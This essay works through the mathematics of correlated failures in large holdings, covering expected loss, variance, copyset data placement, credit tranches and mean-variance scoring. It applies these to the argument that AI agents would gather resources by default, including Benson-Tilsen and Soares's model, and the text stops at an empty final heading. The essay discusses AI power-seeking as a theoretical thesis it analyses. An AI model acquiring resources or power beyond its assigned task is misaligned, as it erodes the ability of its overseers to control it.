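# Correlated failures and large holdings: effects on expected loss and on its spread

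## The question, the model and the terms

Correlated failure is the tendency of separate things to fail together, as can happen with machines that run the same software, loans to borrowers in one town, or houses on one hillside. Insurers, banks and engineers have to account for it because it makes the total loss vary more than it would if failures were unrelated. Most periods have few failures, and an occasional period has many. The average loss over many periods doesn't change, as long as each item's own chance of failing stays the same and each failure costs the same.

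An agent (a person, a firm or an AI system) that owns more has more that can break, and things often break together. Whether this makes owning more a losing proposition beyond some size depends on who the agent is and how the failures are linked. A fairly short calculation can usually settle the question for a given agent and holding.

In work on AI, the question comes up in connection with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, including gathering resources, even if their goals were harmless. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argued more generally that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Matter and energy can serve almost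 any purpose, and Bostrom points out that even an agent that cares about one small place could use a surplus to build backups and defences for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) models the argument mathematically, assuming that resources are never detrimental because they only add to what an agent can do. Critics doubt that agents will pursue something just because it is useful. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* observes that a billion dollars would help most people, but few try to get it because the attempt takes time and may fail. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but suggests that it may predict little, except about agents with a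 good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The doubt here is narrower than any of these. Once the resources are in hand, perhaps a large holding is fragile enough to cancel their benefit. The best-known general statement of this idea comes from research on big construction projects. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) proposes that as a system grows, the shock needed to break it shrinks relative to its size. For example, killing a cat might take a stone twice the cat's weight, while killing an elephant might take a boulder only half the elephant's weight. The paper's evidence is a set of 245 large dams, each a single object that works or fails as a whole. A hundred small generators in a hundred valleys may have the same output as one dam without having its weaknesses. The proposition therefore cannot simply be applied to large collections, which need their own model.

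### The model

An agent holds n units. A unit is any item that either survives a period or fails in it: a machine, a loan, a site. Each unit is worth 1, and a unit that fails loses all of its value. Write X₁ for the loss on the first unit, which is 1 if the unit fails and 0 if it survives, X₂ for the loss on the second, and so on. The total loss is then

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ,

which is simply the number of failures.

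Every unit has the same probability, p, of failing in the period. If a unit fails in one year out of ten, p is 0.1, whether or not its failures coincide with those of other units. Much of the confusion about correlated failure comes from letting p change while discussing something else.

The running example has 100 units with p = 0.1 and, where the price matters, a price of 0.85 per unit. The model has no partial damage, repairs or differences between units, and it counts only the holder's own loss. Harm to outsiders has its own literature. For instance, Taleb and Tapiero (2010), in *Risk externalities and too big to fail*, study firms whose own losses stop at their capital while the losses they inflict on others have no limit. Such a firm can be a good investment for its owners even if it is a serious danger to everyone else.

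### Mean, spread and correlation

The expected value, or mean, of an uncertain amount is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. For the loss on one unit, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The name is a little misleading, since no unit in this model can lose a tenth of its value. The figure is the average loss over a long run of periods. The expected loss of a holding is the mean of L.

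Spread is how far the amount lost varies around its mean. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A unit that fails has a loss 0.9 above the mean, and a unit that survives has a loss 0.1 below it, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. For one unit with failure probability p, the general formula is p(1 − p). The variance is in squared units of value, so people often quote its square root, the standard deviation, which is 0.3 here.

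With two units a new quantity enters, the chance that both fail. Call it q. Two failures are independent if news about one unit does not alter the odds for the other, and in that case q is p × p, or 0.01. The correlation, ρ, measures how far q exceeds this figure, on a scale fixed by p:

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

At ρ = 0 the failures are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 1 the units fail together or not at all. Negative values, where one unit's failure makes the other's less likely, are also possible, but they make the total vary less and are rarely a concern. If two units' failures are uncorrelated, they are also independent, but for larger groups independence is a stronger condition, since three units can be uncorrelated pair by pair and still depend on one another as a group.

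The table gives the probabilities of the four joint outcomes for units A and B at three levels of correlation, with p = 0.1 throughout.

| Outcome | Loss | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 0 | 0.81 | 0.828 | 0.9 |
| Only A fails | 1 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Only B fails | 1 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Both fail | 2 | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| **Expected loss** | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
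| **Variance** | | 0.18 | 0.216 | 0.36 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.6 |

In every column, A's chance of failing is the sum of "only A fails" and "both fail", which is always 0.1. Moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.2 lowers the probability of each single failure by 0.018. Half of the total reduction of 0.036 goes to the double failure and half to the case where both survive. The double failure then adds 2 × 0.018 = 0.036 more to the expected loss and the single failures add 0.036 less, so the expected loss stays the same. The variance rises by a fifth because no failures and two failures have both become more likely, while a single failure has become less likely.

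Correlation changes B's chance of failing once the owner knows whether A has failed, but B's overall chance stays at 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, if A fails, the chance that B fails as well is 0.028 / 0.1 = 0.28, nearly three times the usual figure. If A survives, B's chance of failing drops to 0.072 / 0.9 = 0.08. A survives nine times out of ten, so the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.1. People who feel that correlation must make a holding worse on average probably have the alarming 0.28 in mind.

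Correlation can appear to raise the expected loss when an example also raises p, each unit's probability of failure. Suppose that the two units fail independently with probability 0.1, and that we then add an earthquake with a 2% chance of destroying both. The expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.236 because the earthquake gives each unit another way to fail, which raises p from 0.1 to 0.118. Two independent units with p = 0.118 would have the same expected loss. To isolate the effect of correlation, one has to keep p at 0.1 and change only how often the units fail together.

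### Why failures come together

The number ρ measures how much failures coincide, but not why they do. The reason matters because some links between failures affect only the spread of the loss, while others change its mean.

The simplest link between failures is a shared cause, an outside event that makes many units fail at once without any unit harming another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking tool had let through a file with bad data, and machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It did not affect Mac or Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline for those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike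 outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines, though a single company could have nearly all its computers affected.

Each computer crashed because it loaded the same file, not because another computer had crashed. If a company had bought one more machine the week before, its existing machines would have been no more likely to crash. The correlation also depended on what the company owned. Two Windows machines with the same security software were almost certain to crash together if both were online, but a Windows machine and a Linux machine were not.

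Fire works differently because it can spread by contagion, meaning that one unit's failure directly raises the chance that others fail. A photograph accompanying *Structure Separation Experiments*, a research programme of the US standards agency NIST, shows a house in the path of California's 2018 Camp Fire about to ignite from a burning shed 2.4 metres from its eaves. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a team at California Polytechnic State University examined 15,082 structures in the burned areas. Kenny's *Cal Poly Study Finds Building Density Was Strongest Predictor of Home Loss* reports that each additional nearby structure per hectare significantly raised the probability that a building was destroyed. *2025 LA County Wildfires Early Insights* (2025), from IBHS, an American institute for building safety, describes a similar pattern in Pacific Palisades. Ignitions stayed scattered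 where houses stood 30 to 70 feet apart, and the fire became a conflagration where the gaps were 8 to 14 feet. The densest part of the Palisades was also generally the oldest, so some of the difference may come from how the houses were built.

An owner who builds a second house close to the first therefore makes the first less safe, whereas buying another computer did not make the existing ones less safe. This risk depends on the distance between the houses, not on who owns them, so a hundred houses in a hundred towns do not pose it to one another. In models of contagion, p means the chance that a unit fails on its own, and its total chance of failing is higher. Real disasters often combine contagion with a shared cause. In the Los Angeles fires, for example, a drought and a windstorm also affected every house at once.

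In the third case, even if the failures are independent, the total loss depends on how many happen together. Microsoft posted instructions for repairing the crashed computers by hand. An office might have 100 of them and one technician who needs 15 minutes to repair each. If the machines crash on 100 different days, the office loses 25 machine-hours in all. If they all crash one morning, the last machine is out of use for 25 hours even if the technician works without a break, and the office loses about 1,260 machine-hours, roughly fifty times as many for the same number of failures. Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, illustrates the principle with an old story about a king who swore to crush his son with a great stone and kept his oath by having the stone broken up and the boy pelted with the pieces.

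Something similar happened in Los Angeles, where IBHS notes that the hydrant system was built to fight one or two house fires at a time and lost pressure when hundreds of houses were burning. The shortage of water made each fire costlier, because a fire that a crew could have put out on an ordinary night destroyed the whole house. It also made the contagion worse, because the fire could spread further.

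### The questions in order

The following questions, taken one at a time, help determine whether correlated failure is a reason for a particular agent to hold less.

1. What is the mean? In the basic model this needs only n and p.
2. What is the spread? Here ρ comes in, and the running example uses 0.2 for every pair of units.
3. What does one more unit cost, and what does it add on average? A holding can have a large expected loss and still be worth enlarging.
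4. How does this agent value spread? A risk-neutral agent ranks options by their expected amount alone. A risk-averse agent, offered two options with the same expected amount, prefers the one with less spread. Some agents also face ruin, a minimum below which they cannot recover.
5. Is the cost proportional to the number of failures? If ten failures at once cost more than ten times as much as one, correlation can raise the expected cost even though the expected number of failures is unchanged.
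6. Does a unit's chance of failing depend on n? It can where there is contagion, and most of all in a cascade, where units that fall to earlier failures go on to bring down more.

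## Computing the expected loss and the spread

The expected loss of a holding is np, the number of units n times the failure probability p, regardless of how failures are correlated. With p = 0.1, a hundred units lose 10 per period on average, and a thousand lose 100.

### The mean

The proof starts from a list of everything that could happen in the period. An outcome is a complete record of which units fail and which survive, so two units have four possible outcomes and n units have 2ⁿ. Write P(ω) for the probability of outcome ω, and X₁(ω) for the loss on unit 1 in that outcome. The expected loss is the sum over all outcomes

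E[L] = Σ P(ω) × [X₁(ω) + X₂(ω) + … + Xₙ(ω)].

The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can first add the terms for unit 1, which gives Σ P(ω)X₁(ω). Since X₁ is 1 in the outcomes where unit 1 fails and 0 in the rest, this sum is the total probability of the outcomes where it fails, which is p. Each of the other units also contributes p, so the total for all n units is np.

In the MIT lecture slides *Linearity of Expectation*, Meyer (2013) proves the general rule by the same rearrangement and notes that it also holds for dependent variables. Correlation changes the probabilities of individual outcomes, but it changes the sum for unit 1 only if it changes how often unit 1 fails.

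*Expectation and Copysets* (Jaffray, 2026) illustrates the rule with a trading firm's puzzle about the average total of the top two cards in a shuffled deck, where an ace counts as 1 and a king as 13. Each card, taken on its own, has an average rank of 7, so the average total is 14. A low first card leaves fewer low cards for the second, but this dependence doesn't change the average total.

The rule requires p to stay fixed, which it did not in the earthquake example. It also requires the averages to exist, as the notes to Harvard Statistics 110's *Lecture 10* point out. They exist in the running example because no unit can lose more than 1. But a unit that could lose 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on would have an infinite average loss, since each possibility adds 1 to the sum. Any holding that included it would also have an infinite expected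 loss, so comparing holdings by their means would be pointless.

### The spread

To compute the variance, let D₁ = X₁ − p be the amount by which the loss on unit 1 differs from its average, and define D₂ to Dₙ in the same way. The total loss differs from its average by D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ, and the variance is the average of the square of this sum.

Multiplying out the square gives n squared terms, such as D₁², and n(n − 1) products of two different units, such as D₁D₂. A squared term averages p(1 − p), the variance of one unit. A product averages q − p², where q is the chance that both units fail, and by the definition of ρ this equals ρp(1 − p). Adding everything up gives

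Var(L) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In *Credit risk assessment of fixed income portfolios*, Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes use this formula for pools of bonds. They use a single ρ for every pair because, they argue, defaults are too rare to estimate a separate ρ for each. If ρ differs between pairs, the formula still holds for units with the same p, using the average ρ over all pairs.

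For 100 units there are 100 squared terms and 9,900 products. With p = 0.1, the squared terms contribute 100 × 0.09 = 9 to the variance. At ρ = 0 the products contribute nothing, so the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. At ρ = 0.2 the products add 9,900 × 0.2 × 0.09 = 178.2, so the variance is 187.2 and the standard deviation is about 13.7. Correlation between units therefore accounts for 95% of the variance. At ρ = 1 the variance is 900 and the standard deviation is 30.

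The table repeats the calculation for other holdings. Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the expected loss.

| Units | Expected loss | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 | Relative spread, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 13.7 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 3 |
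| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 134.4 | 300 | 0.09 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,342 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3 |

When a holding grows from 100 to 1,000 units at ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 13.7 to 134.4. This is roughly in proportion to n, as are the increases in the holding's value and expected loss. The variance rises nearly a hundredfold, from 187.2 to 18,072, because in a large correlated holding it grows with the square of n. This does not mean that the danger outgrows the holding, because variance is measured in squared units. Restating a loss in cents instead of dollars multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing the loss itself.

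Dividing the standard deviation by np gives a formula for the relative spread:

√[ ((1 − p)/p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) ].

The holding's size appears only in the term (1 − ρ)/n, which shrinks as n grows. The relative spread therefore shrinks towards zero if failures are independent, which is the benefit of diversification, but only towards √(ρ(1 − p)/p) if they are correlated. In the running example this limit is 1.34, and most of the reduction comes from the first ten units, though adding more never increases the relative spread.

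The credit rating agency Moody's used a "diversity score" that expresses this limit conveniently. The score, which Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes describe and criticise, is the number of independent bonds that would have the same mean and variance as a correlated pool of the same total value. In the notation used here, it is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.2, the score is 4.8 for 100 units and 4.98 for 1,000. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 at this correlation, so the relative spread is no better than with five independent units, however many units an owner has.

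Another agency, Standard & Poor's, used a cruder method for correlation, which it later abandoned. According to Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes, it treated the bonds in a pool as independent and raised their default probability to compensate. Raising the probability increases the mean, which correlation doesn't change, and can't reproduce the spread. The standard deviation for 100 independent units is at most 5, at p = 0.5, while for the correlated units in the running example it is 13.7.

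### Different patterns with the same mean and spread

The values of n, p and ρ determine the mean and the variance, but not how likely each total is. *Default correlation*, a set of lecture notes on credit risk from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explains that correlations describe units only in pairs. Two holdings of 100 units can share p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 and still lose very different amounts in a bad year.

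Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes use a model in which the units sometimes all survive or all fail together. In the running example, this happens in one year out of five on average, and in such a year all 100 units fail with probability 0.1. In the other years the units fail independently. The owner therefore loses everything in 2% of years, nothing in 18%, and about 10 units in the remaining 80%.

The HKUST notes describe a broader family of models where the chance of failure varies from year to year and units fail independently within each year. Suppose that the chance is 0.4 in one year out of six and 0.04 in the other five. The average is still 0.1, and the correlation is exactly 0.2. Of 100 units, about 4 fail in a good year and about 40 in a bad one, but losing all 100 is practically impossible.

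Both models have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 13.7. An agent who cares only about those two figures can treat the models as equivalent, but one who would be ruined by losing everything can't. Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes criticize the diversity score on similar grounds. For a pool of 50 bonds with p = 0.27 and ρ = 0.18, the score implies about a 2% chance of losing at least 80% of the pool, while their own model gives almost 5%. They overstate their case by calling the higher figure the actual probability, since it depends on their assumption that all the bonds sometimes have the same outcome.

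### Why the mean can seem to rise

Even people who know the formulas sometimes find it hard to believe that correlation does not change the mean. In *Expected Credit Loss not dependent on Correlation?*, on a forum for students of financial risk management, rajeshtr asked how this could be true of two bonds when the formula for "A and B" contains their correlation. That formula is E[A] × E[B] plus the correlation times the two standard deviations. With the running example's numbers, it gives 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.028.

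That calculation correctly gives the average of the product of the two losses, which here is the chance that both bonds default. But the loss on a pair of bonds is a sum, as David Harper replied on the forum. The opposite mistake is to look only at the chance that at least one bond defaults, which falls from 0.19 at ρ = 0 to 0.172 at ρ = 0.2, and conclude that correlation makes the holding safer.

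Harper added that one part of the calculation does involve a product. The expected loss on a single loan is the average of a default indicator (1 if the loan defaults, 0 if not) times the share of the loan that the lender fails to recover. If recoveries are worse in years with many defaults, the expected loss can rise. The running example excludes this effect by fixing the loss on a failed unit at 1. Costs that depend on the number of failures need separate treatment.

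The expected loss can also seem to rise for someone who bears only part of the loss. Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes consider a pool of 40 bonds worth $100 in total, with a 12% default probability and 40% recovery after a default, so the expected loss is $7.20. Equity investors take the first $20 of losses, mezzanine investors the next $10, and senior investors the rest. The table converts the paper's percentages into dollars.

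| Correlation | Equity | Mezzanine | Senior | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.20 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $7.20 |
| 0.5 | $4.80 | $0.60 | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| 1 | $2.40 | $1.20 | $3.60 | $7.20 |

Correlation raises the expected loss on a senior share. Equity investors gain as much as the other two groups lose, so someone who owned the whole pool would see no change in expected loss.

A subtler mistake is to treat the expected loss after a known failure as the overall expected loss. Once an owner learns that one particular unit has failed, each of the other 99 has a 0.28 chance of failing at ρ = 0.2, as in the two-unit example. The expected loss for the period is then 1 + 99 × 0.28 = 28.72, compared with 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 under independence. If that unit survives, the expected loss is 99 × 0.08 = 7.92. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall expected loss of 0.1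 × 28.72 + 0.9 × 7.92 = 10, the same as under independence.

The higher figure is the average, taken over failed units, of how many others failed in the same year. In the model with good and bad years, six years have about 60 failures on average, 40 of them in the one bad year. Two thirds of failures therefore occur in bad years, although only a sixth of years are bad, so an average over failures gives bad years more weight than an average over years does.

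Specialists make the same mistake. Iliadis and Venkatesan (2014), in *Expected Annual Fraction of Data Loss as a Metric*, analyse computer systems that keep several copies of all data and make new copies when a storage device fails. With three copies, data is permanently lost only if a second device fails while the system is replacing the first, and a third fails before the system has finished copying the data that is down to its last copy. Among the cases that end in data loss, the second failure tends to come less than halfway through the first repair, because an early second failure leaves more data to copy and so more time for a third. Iliadis and Venkatesan calculate that assuming the second failure comes halfway through, on average, makes the estimated size of a loss a quarter too low.

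The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), which explains a set of international rules for banks, distinguishes a borrower's average default probability from the higher probability in a severe year. Banks are supposed to cover the average loss through their prices and provisions, as a normal cost of lending. The severe-year figure helps determine how much capital they need to survive.

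People can also mistake the typical year for the average one, which is one reason short failure records mislead. With 100 independent units, the number of failures falls between 4 and 16 in about 97% of years, so almost any year gives a fair idea of the mean. In the model with good and bad years, five years out of six have about 4 failures. An owner has a 40% chance of going five years without a bad one, and might reasonably start to budget for 4. When 40 units then fail, the expected loss seems to have jumped, though it was 10 all along.

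Iliadis and Venkatesan similarly warn that a storage system with an expected annual loss of 0.1% of its data doesn't necessarily lose 0.1% every year. One system might lose 1% about once in ten years and another 10% about once in a century, and both would have the same average.

### The Copysets study

Data centre engineers have changed the pattern of losses without changing the mean. Large storage systems divide data into small chunks and keep copies of each, usually three, on different servers. In the early 2010s, the servers were commonly chosen more or less at random. This works well when servers fail one at a time, because many other servers hold copies of the lost chunks and can help replace them.

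Power cuts are harder to deal with. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) reports that a given data centre has one or two a year, and that 0.5% to 1% of the servers typically fail to restart afterwards. In a cluster of 5,000 servers, 1% is 50, and the chance that all three copies of a particular chunk were on those 50 is a little under one in a million. A cluster of this size running RAMCloud, a storage system developed at Stanford, might hold 40 million chunks. It would lose about 38 of them on average, and the chance of losing at least one is 99.99%.

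More copies would help, but Cidon and colleagues estimate that clusters of thousands of servers would need at least five, which would nearly double the cost of storage. They instead proposed changing where the copies are stored. They call a set of servers that holds all the copies of some chunk a copyset, so the system loses data only when every server in a copyset fails. Random placement creates an enormous number of copysets. The operator can minimize that number by dividing the servers into fixed groups of three and keeping all copies of a chunk within one group.

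Their small example has nine servers, which can form 84 groups of three. Three servers fail at random, and the copies are either spread evenly over all 84 groups or kept in three fixed groups.

| | All 84 groups in use | Three fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing some data | 1 | 3/84, or about 0.036 |
| Share of data lost when this happens | 1/84 | 1/3 |
| Average share lost | 1/84 | 1/84 |

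In a 5,000-server cluster, fixed groups reduce the chance of losing data in a power cut from 99.99% to 0.15%. With one power cut a year, the cluster would average 625 years between losses. Each loss would destroy everything the affected group had stored.

Cidon and colleagues state that the expected data loss is the same under any placement policy, but their published figures don't quite agree with this. They give the loss as about 344 MB per power cut under random placement, and as 64 GB once in 625 years under fixed groups. The second figure is about 102 MB a year, less than a third of the first. Cidon's doctoral dissertation, *Data Durability in Cloud Storage Systems* (2015), repeats both numbers.

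The discrepancy probably comes from how copies were counted. *MinCopysets*, an earlier draft by Cidon, Stutsman and colleagues, lists 192 GB of storage per server, but its formula counts only 64 GB of distinct data per server, which would make sense if the 192 GB consisted of three copies. A failed group of three servers would then lose 192 GB of distinct data instead of 64 GB. Spread over 625 years, that is about 307 MB a year, close enough to 344 MB that rounding could explain the remaining difference.

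Because this is a reconstruction, the claim that both policies have the same average loss should rest on the proof. Under either policy, every chunk has copies on three servers. If every set of three servers is equally likely to fail in a power cut, every chunk has the same chance of being lost, and the average loss is that chance times the amount of data. The draft also includes a simulation of 1,000 servers, in which the two policies lost almost the same number of chunks on average.

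Since the mean loss is the same under both policies, a preference between them must depend on something else. Kannan Muthukkaruppan, who led one of Facebook's database teams, told the researchers that losing even a single block of data created a lot of work, because engineers had to find and recover it. Fewer, larger incidents were therefore much better for the same amount of data lost per year. Robert Chansler of LinkedIn gave another reason to prefer fewer incidents, which is that applications often recompute an entire data set when any part of it is missing.

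In an example from Cidon's dissertation, a cluster holds 100 chunks, and each chunk lasts an average of 100 years before it disappears. The cluster loses data about once a year if the chunks disappear at separate times, but about once a century if they all disappear together. Either way, it loses an average of one chunk a year. Suppose that every incident takes a week of work to handle, however much data is lost. The operators then spend about 100 weeks per century on incidents in the first case and about one week in the second.

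Luiz André Barroso of Google pointed out that some operators might prefer frequent small losses, because these put less sudden strain on the system during recovery. Fixed groups can also make recovery slow, because when one server fails, only two others hold its data. Cidon and colleagues therefore designed a compromise that places each server in several groups with little overlap. For a Facebook cluster of 5,000 servers, where engineers had already restricted the placement of copies, the compromise reduced the chance of losing data in a power cut from 22.8% to 0.78%. In tests on a cluster of 39 servers, it made recovery from a single failure about 5% to 20% slower.

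CockroachDB (2018), a design proposal for a distributed database, later recommended copysets to reduce the chance of data loss when several servers fail together. Kleppmann (2017), in *The probability of data loss in large clusters*, found that with random placement, losing some data can be more likely than losing a particular server, even if servers fail independently. If each server has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given period, a cluster of 8,000 has about a 0.2% chance of losing all three copies of some piece of data. This chance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the cluster, but the expected share of data lost stays at one part in a billion, because that is the chance that three given servers all fail.

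The equality no longer holds if the placement of copies changes each chunk's chance of being lost. In the same dissertation, Cidon proposed keeping the third copy elsewhere, such as in a remote data centre. A power cut at the main site can't destroy that copy, so each chunk is safer and the average loss falls.

Repair speed can have the same effect. Iliadis and Venkatesan studied servers that fail independently, at different times, and can lose data if more fail before the system has made new copies. Wide scattering lets many servers share the copying, so each chunk spends less time at risk. With 64 servers and three copies of everything, their formulas give an average annual loss about 30,000 times smaller for scattered copies than for fixed groups. Cidon and colleagues found no such advantage because they studied power cuts, in which servers fail all at once and leave no time for repairs.

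## Whether one more unit can leave its holder worse off

Measured by what survives, an extra unit can't leave its holder worse off if it is free, its failure harms no other unit, and it brings no liability, such as a bill for removing the wreck. The extra unit does raise both the expected loss and its spread, but these figures measure what the holder loses, not what the holder has left at the end of the period.

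### Comparing holdings outcome by outcome

Suppose the owner of unit A can get unit B for free. The table shows the four joint outcomes at ρ = 0.2, using the probabilities from the earlier two-unit example.

| Outcome | Probability | Survivors if the owner has A | Survivors if the owner has A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A fails | 0.072 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B fails | 0.072 | 1 | 1 |
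| Both fail | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

The owner of both units never has fewer survivors than the owner of A alone, and has one more in each of the first two rows, which together have a probability of 0.9. A different ρ would change the probabilities but not the last two columns, so the owner of both units never has fewer survivors at any correlation.

The argument works for a holding of any size. Write Sₙ(ω) for the number of survivors among the first n units in outcome ω. Then

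Sₙ₊₁(ω) = Sₙ(ω) + 1 − Xₙ₊₁(ω),

and since Xₙ₊₁ is 0 or 1, the larger holding has either one more survivor or the same number. Any agent that prefers more to less will therefore like the larger holding at least as much, without needing to know p or ρ. This includes risk-averse agents. It also includes agents that face ruin if they have fewer than some number of survivors, because an extra unit can't lower the chance of reaching that number.

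Accepting unit B raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.46, but it also cuts the chance of ending with nothing from 0.1 to 0.028. The added spread comes from the new possibility of having two survivors. The largest possible loss also rises from 1 to 2, because the free unit raises the starting point from which we measure the loss. An owner who loses both units still ends up with nothing, the same as an owner who loses their only unit. An agent that suffers from losing things, apart from having fewer of them, might reasonably decline the free unit, but that distress counts as a liability.

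Mean-variance scoring, a common way to rank risky investments, can conflict with this argument. It subtracts some multiple of the variance from the expected amount. If the multiple is one half, 100 free machines at ρ = 0.2 score 90 − 93.6 = −3.6, while owning nothing scores 0. An investor using this score would turn down the machines even though they can't cost anything. The score goes wrong because subtracting variance penalises unexpectedly good years as well as bad ones.

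In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (2009), Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues call mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" where they fail to rank more wealth above less. They propose a corrected version that agrees with the original elsewhere. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) explains that the correction lets the investor set aside part of the wealth before calculating the score. In one of that paper's examples, a position with a worse trade-off between mean and variance than its rival scores higher if the investor gives away 0.9 in one of the outcomes. A score that improves when the investor gives money away is flawed, so a low score is no reason to refuse free units.

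### The chance of losing everything

With independent failures, the chance that all n units fail is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If the units always fail together, the chance is p however many there are. At ρ = 0.2 the chance depends on the pattern of failures, so the table uses both earlier models. In one, each unit's chance of failure is 0.04 in good years and 0.4 in bad years. In the other, either every unit fails or none does in one year out of five.

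| Units | Independent | ρ = 0.2, good and bad years | ρ = 0.2, sometimes a shared fate | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000017 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Adding a unit never raises the probability of losing the whole holding, because 101 units can all fail only if the first 100 do. Correlation removes some or all of the protection that extra units give, but even at ρ = 1, an owner of 100 units is no more likely to lose everything than an owner of one.

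With independent units, however, the chance of at least one failure rises from 10% for one unit to more than 99.99% for 100, which may be why large holdings seem fragile. For most owners, one failure among 100 matters little. It matters more if every incident has a fixed cost, as it did for the engineers who had to track down each lost block of data. But such a cost is a liability and so violates the third condition.

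### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

The formal argument that agents will gather resources rests on a similar comparison. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent assigns some of its resources to the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are possible there. The region's next state depends only on its current state and the action, and the action may also use up resources or produce new ones. The agent then has

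next pool = (current pool − assigned resources) ∪ resources coming back from all regions.

The agent values the final state of each region separately and adds up the values. It may be indifferent to a region, meaning that it values all of the region's possible states equally. The model is meant to show whether the agent would still take resources from such a region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that returns, at every step, at least the resources the agent put in, and at some step produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. This strictly fits their definition only if a single time step is long enough for the panels to return that energy.

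According to their Lemma 1, any feasible plan that gains no resources from a certain region remains feasible when a cheap lunch is added there, provided the lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves idle or already assigns to that region. If the agent is indifferent to the region, the combined plan is exactly as good as the original.

The proof is by induction over the time steps. Both plans start with the same pool. If the combined plan's pool at one step contains everything in the original plan's pool, the agent can supply all the other regions as before. The cheap lunch returns whatever it uses, so the combined plan's next pool also contains everything in the original's. The other regions therefore go through the same states under both plans.

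The lemma shows only that the extra resources do no harm. Another theorem shows that if the resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan gathers some from the region. This is true even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The claim that resources "are never detrimental" depends on the larger pool always containing the smaller one. Several assumptions guarantee this, and breakage is more likely to violate some of them than others.

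One assumption is that a state and an action together determine the next state. Random breakage violates this, but we can easily repair the proof by fixing an outcome ω, which settles every chance event in advance, and applying the proof to each outcome separately. But breakage also means that fewer activities count as cheap lunches. If an agent sends ten machines to a region where some may break, it could end up with fewer than ten, and the lemma no longer applies.

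The model also assumes that actions in one region have no direct effect on the others, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is "not entirely realistic". Failures can be correlated through a shared cause without violating this assumption. A drought, for example, affects every region whether or not the agent has put more machines in one of them. But a fire that starts among the new machines and spreads to another region violates the assumption, because the agent may lose something it would otherwise have kept.

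The last assumption is that resources the agent leaves unassigned stay intact and cause no trouble. Rust alone wouldn't undermine the argument, since the original stock would rust just as fast without the extra items. But a leaking drum of solvent would undermine it if the owner had to pay to remove the drum, because the owner would be better off without it.

Correlation by itself therefore leaves the argument standing, while contagion and liabilities do not.

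### How far such results reach

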